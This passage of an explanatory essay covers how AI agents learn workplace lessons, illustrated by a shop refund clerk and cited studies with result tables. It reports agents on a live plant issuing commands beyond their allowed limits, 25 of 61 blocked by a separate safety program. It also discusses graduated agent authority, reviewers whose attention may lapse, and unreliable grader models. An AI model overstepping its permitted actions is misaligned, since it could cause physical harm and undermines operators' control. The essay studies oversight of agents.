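An answer is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies. The clerk's answer is consistent with her being a habitual liar. But assuming she is honest about a question like this is much easier to defend than assuming a complete model of her biases. The honesty assumption is weakest when she has something to lose, for instance if an honest answer would reveal that she refuses claims to earn a bonus.

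Nisbett and Wilson's results are a reason to ask about facts where possible. Their participants were also poor at predicting what would influence them, and answering the question about day 45 requires a prediction. The manager could ask whether the clerk has permission to approve late claims, and check her answer against the shop's rules. If she doesn't have permission, her refusals aren't evidence of what she thinks about those claims.

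Asking questions takes less effort than recording every thought, but somebody has to know what to ask. The coding agent that broke two unwritten conventions did not detect that anything was missing, so it would have had no question to ask a developer. A system that asks about everything avoids this problem but saves the clerk no work.

### Writing down the lessons

Many workplaces already record reasons in incident reports and logbooks. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested whether agents use these records. Their setting was a plant that dries air for industrial rooms, where operators keep a journal of faults and what they learned from them. One lesson was that a status flag can show normal operation while the drying unit is going through an abnormal cycle.

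The researchers gave four AI models the plant's data from four past incidents and asked for a diagnosis. They supplied the lesson from each incident in one of three ways. It was part of a description of the plant in the model's instructions, or the original journal record was in the instructions, or the record was only in the journal, which the model could search. The scores are the share of available points, and a bonus can push them slightly above 1:

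| Incident | Lesson in the plant description | Journal record in the instructions | Record only in the journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drying unit oscillates | 0.885 | 0.922 | 0.642 |
| Shutdowns at low airflow | 1.019 | 1.023 | 0.856 |
| Drying unit keeps stopping itself | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.291 |
| Settings changed from outside | 0.480 | 0.550 | 0.396 |

On every incident, the models did worst when they had to find the lesson themselves, mainly because they rarely searched for it. In an earlier round of the study, they used the search tool in 4 of 80 diagnosis trials, and two of the models never used it.

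Putting the original record in the instructions worked at least as well as a written lesson, but the researchers had chosen the right record in advance. An agent facing a new fault doesn't know which record it needs, and the plant's journal and documents run to about 1.5 million characters, compared with about 45,000 for the description with its lessons. So somebody has to turn records into lessons before the agent needs them. The study covers one plant, but a refund agent with access to years of old emails could easily have the same problem.

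An agent can learn lessons about what works and still not know what it is allowed to do. When Joo and Kim let agents change settings on the live plant, a separate safety program refused 25 of 61 commands. In 11 cases the agent had tried to change the temperature of the chilled water, an adjustment recommended in the plant description but off limits in that run. The agents had to discover the limits from the refusals, so they weren't being disobedient, but without the safety program these commands would have reached the plant.

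*KUPAS MASTER* (2026) describes a Shanghai company's platform that tries to record the limits of practitioners' lessons along with the lessons themselves. The platform divides each case into context, cues, judgement, action, boundaries and outcome, and asks the practitioner follow-up questions when something is missing. For example, the record for a practitioner who mediates workplace injury disputes states that a mediator cannot replace a court's decision. In the company's evaluation on 177 professional questions, an agent scored 70.63 without the records, 79.75 when it could search the raw records and 89.58 with the structured lessons.

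Written lessons can also be wrong or out of date. Liu and colleagues warn that a false entry in an agent's memory persists and spreads to later work, and that current memory systems don't separate what somebody has checked from what the agent has assumed. If a clerk notes that one courier always marks parcels as delivered a day early, the shop needs to know who will delete the note when the courier stops doing this.

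### Giving an agent authority as corrections fall

A shop may decide to start using an agent before it is sure what the agent has learned. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose widening an agent's authority one skill at a time. The agent first only observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then writes drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally acts alone under monitoring. Let $\rho_t$ be the share of outputs that needed correcting in the $t$-th batch of work. Beyond the first stage, the agent can move up only if

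$$\rho_t < \rho_{t-3} \quad \text{and} \quad \rho_t \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the highest acceptable rate, and a person also has to authorise the move. If the shop has a reliable way to score quality, enough of the outputs must pass that as well. The agent loses authority automatically if corrections rise too far.

Suppose the manager corrects 10, 8, 5 and then 2 of the agent's decisions in four batches of 50, and the limit is 5%. The correction rate has fallen from 20% to 4%, so the agent qualifies. But the manager may have stopped paying attention. If the agent still gets 20% of decisions wrong and the manager now notices only one error in five, the correction rate is also 4%. Weber and Taneja therefore recommend planting test cases to check that reviewers are still looking. Oddly, their rule would also prevent an agent that never needed a correction from moving up, because its rate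 can't fall below zero.

Weber and Taneja's pilot tested how well a system answered after they had turned a professional's materials into written guidance. The average score was 0.717 with plain document search and 0.957 with the guidance. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, then returned to 0.957 with another way of generating answers. Each test used 40 to 60 prompts, and an AI model scored the answers before any person had reviewed them. The results support writing down an expert's method. The pilot didn't test the promotion rule, so it provides no evidence that falling corrections are a safe basis for giving an agent more authority.

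### Which outcomes count?

Unlike these additions, outcome data can reveal a mistake that the clerk doesn't know about. If the clerk refuses a refund on a kettle and the warehouse later finds that the kettle was faulty, the shop has evidence against the decision, whatever the clerk's reasons were.

Developers of computer-use agents already train on outcomes. ByteDance marks each of its agent's attempts as a pass or a fail, and uses the passes as examples in the later, more specialised stage of training. *PRO-CUA* (2026) describes another common method, which scores each action by how closely it matches an expert's. This is useful when a task takes many steps and the result comes late, but like any prediction score, it can't reveal the expert's mistakes.

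A pass or fail mark is only as reliable as the test that produced it. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting their training transcripts with the model that Anthropic used to score Claude's answers, and this worked even worse than using the plain examples of good behaviour. They think the model's scores were a poor measure of good behaviour in those dilemmas. Recorded outcomes can be misleading too. For example, a clerk may mark a case as resolved when the customer has given up. *KUPAS MASTER* therefore separates expected, reported and verified outcomes.

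Even perfectly accurate records of outcomes don't determine which decision was best. Suppose the shop has 100 doubtful claims of £40 each, of which 70 are honest. A manager can always tell which claims are honest, but checking each one takes £10 worth of time. Every honest customer the shop refuses stops shopping there, which costs the shop £60 in future profit.

| What happens to the 100 claims | Cost this month | Cost including lost customers |
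|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | £0 | £4,200 |
| Approve all | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Escalate all | £3,800 | £3,800 |

Refusing all 100 claims is the best policy by the first measure, which counts no mistakes, and the worst by the second, which counts 70. Customers might prefer to count how many honest people got their money back, and by that measure it makes no difference whether the shop approves the claims or escalates them.
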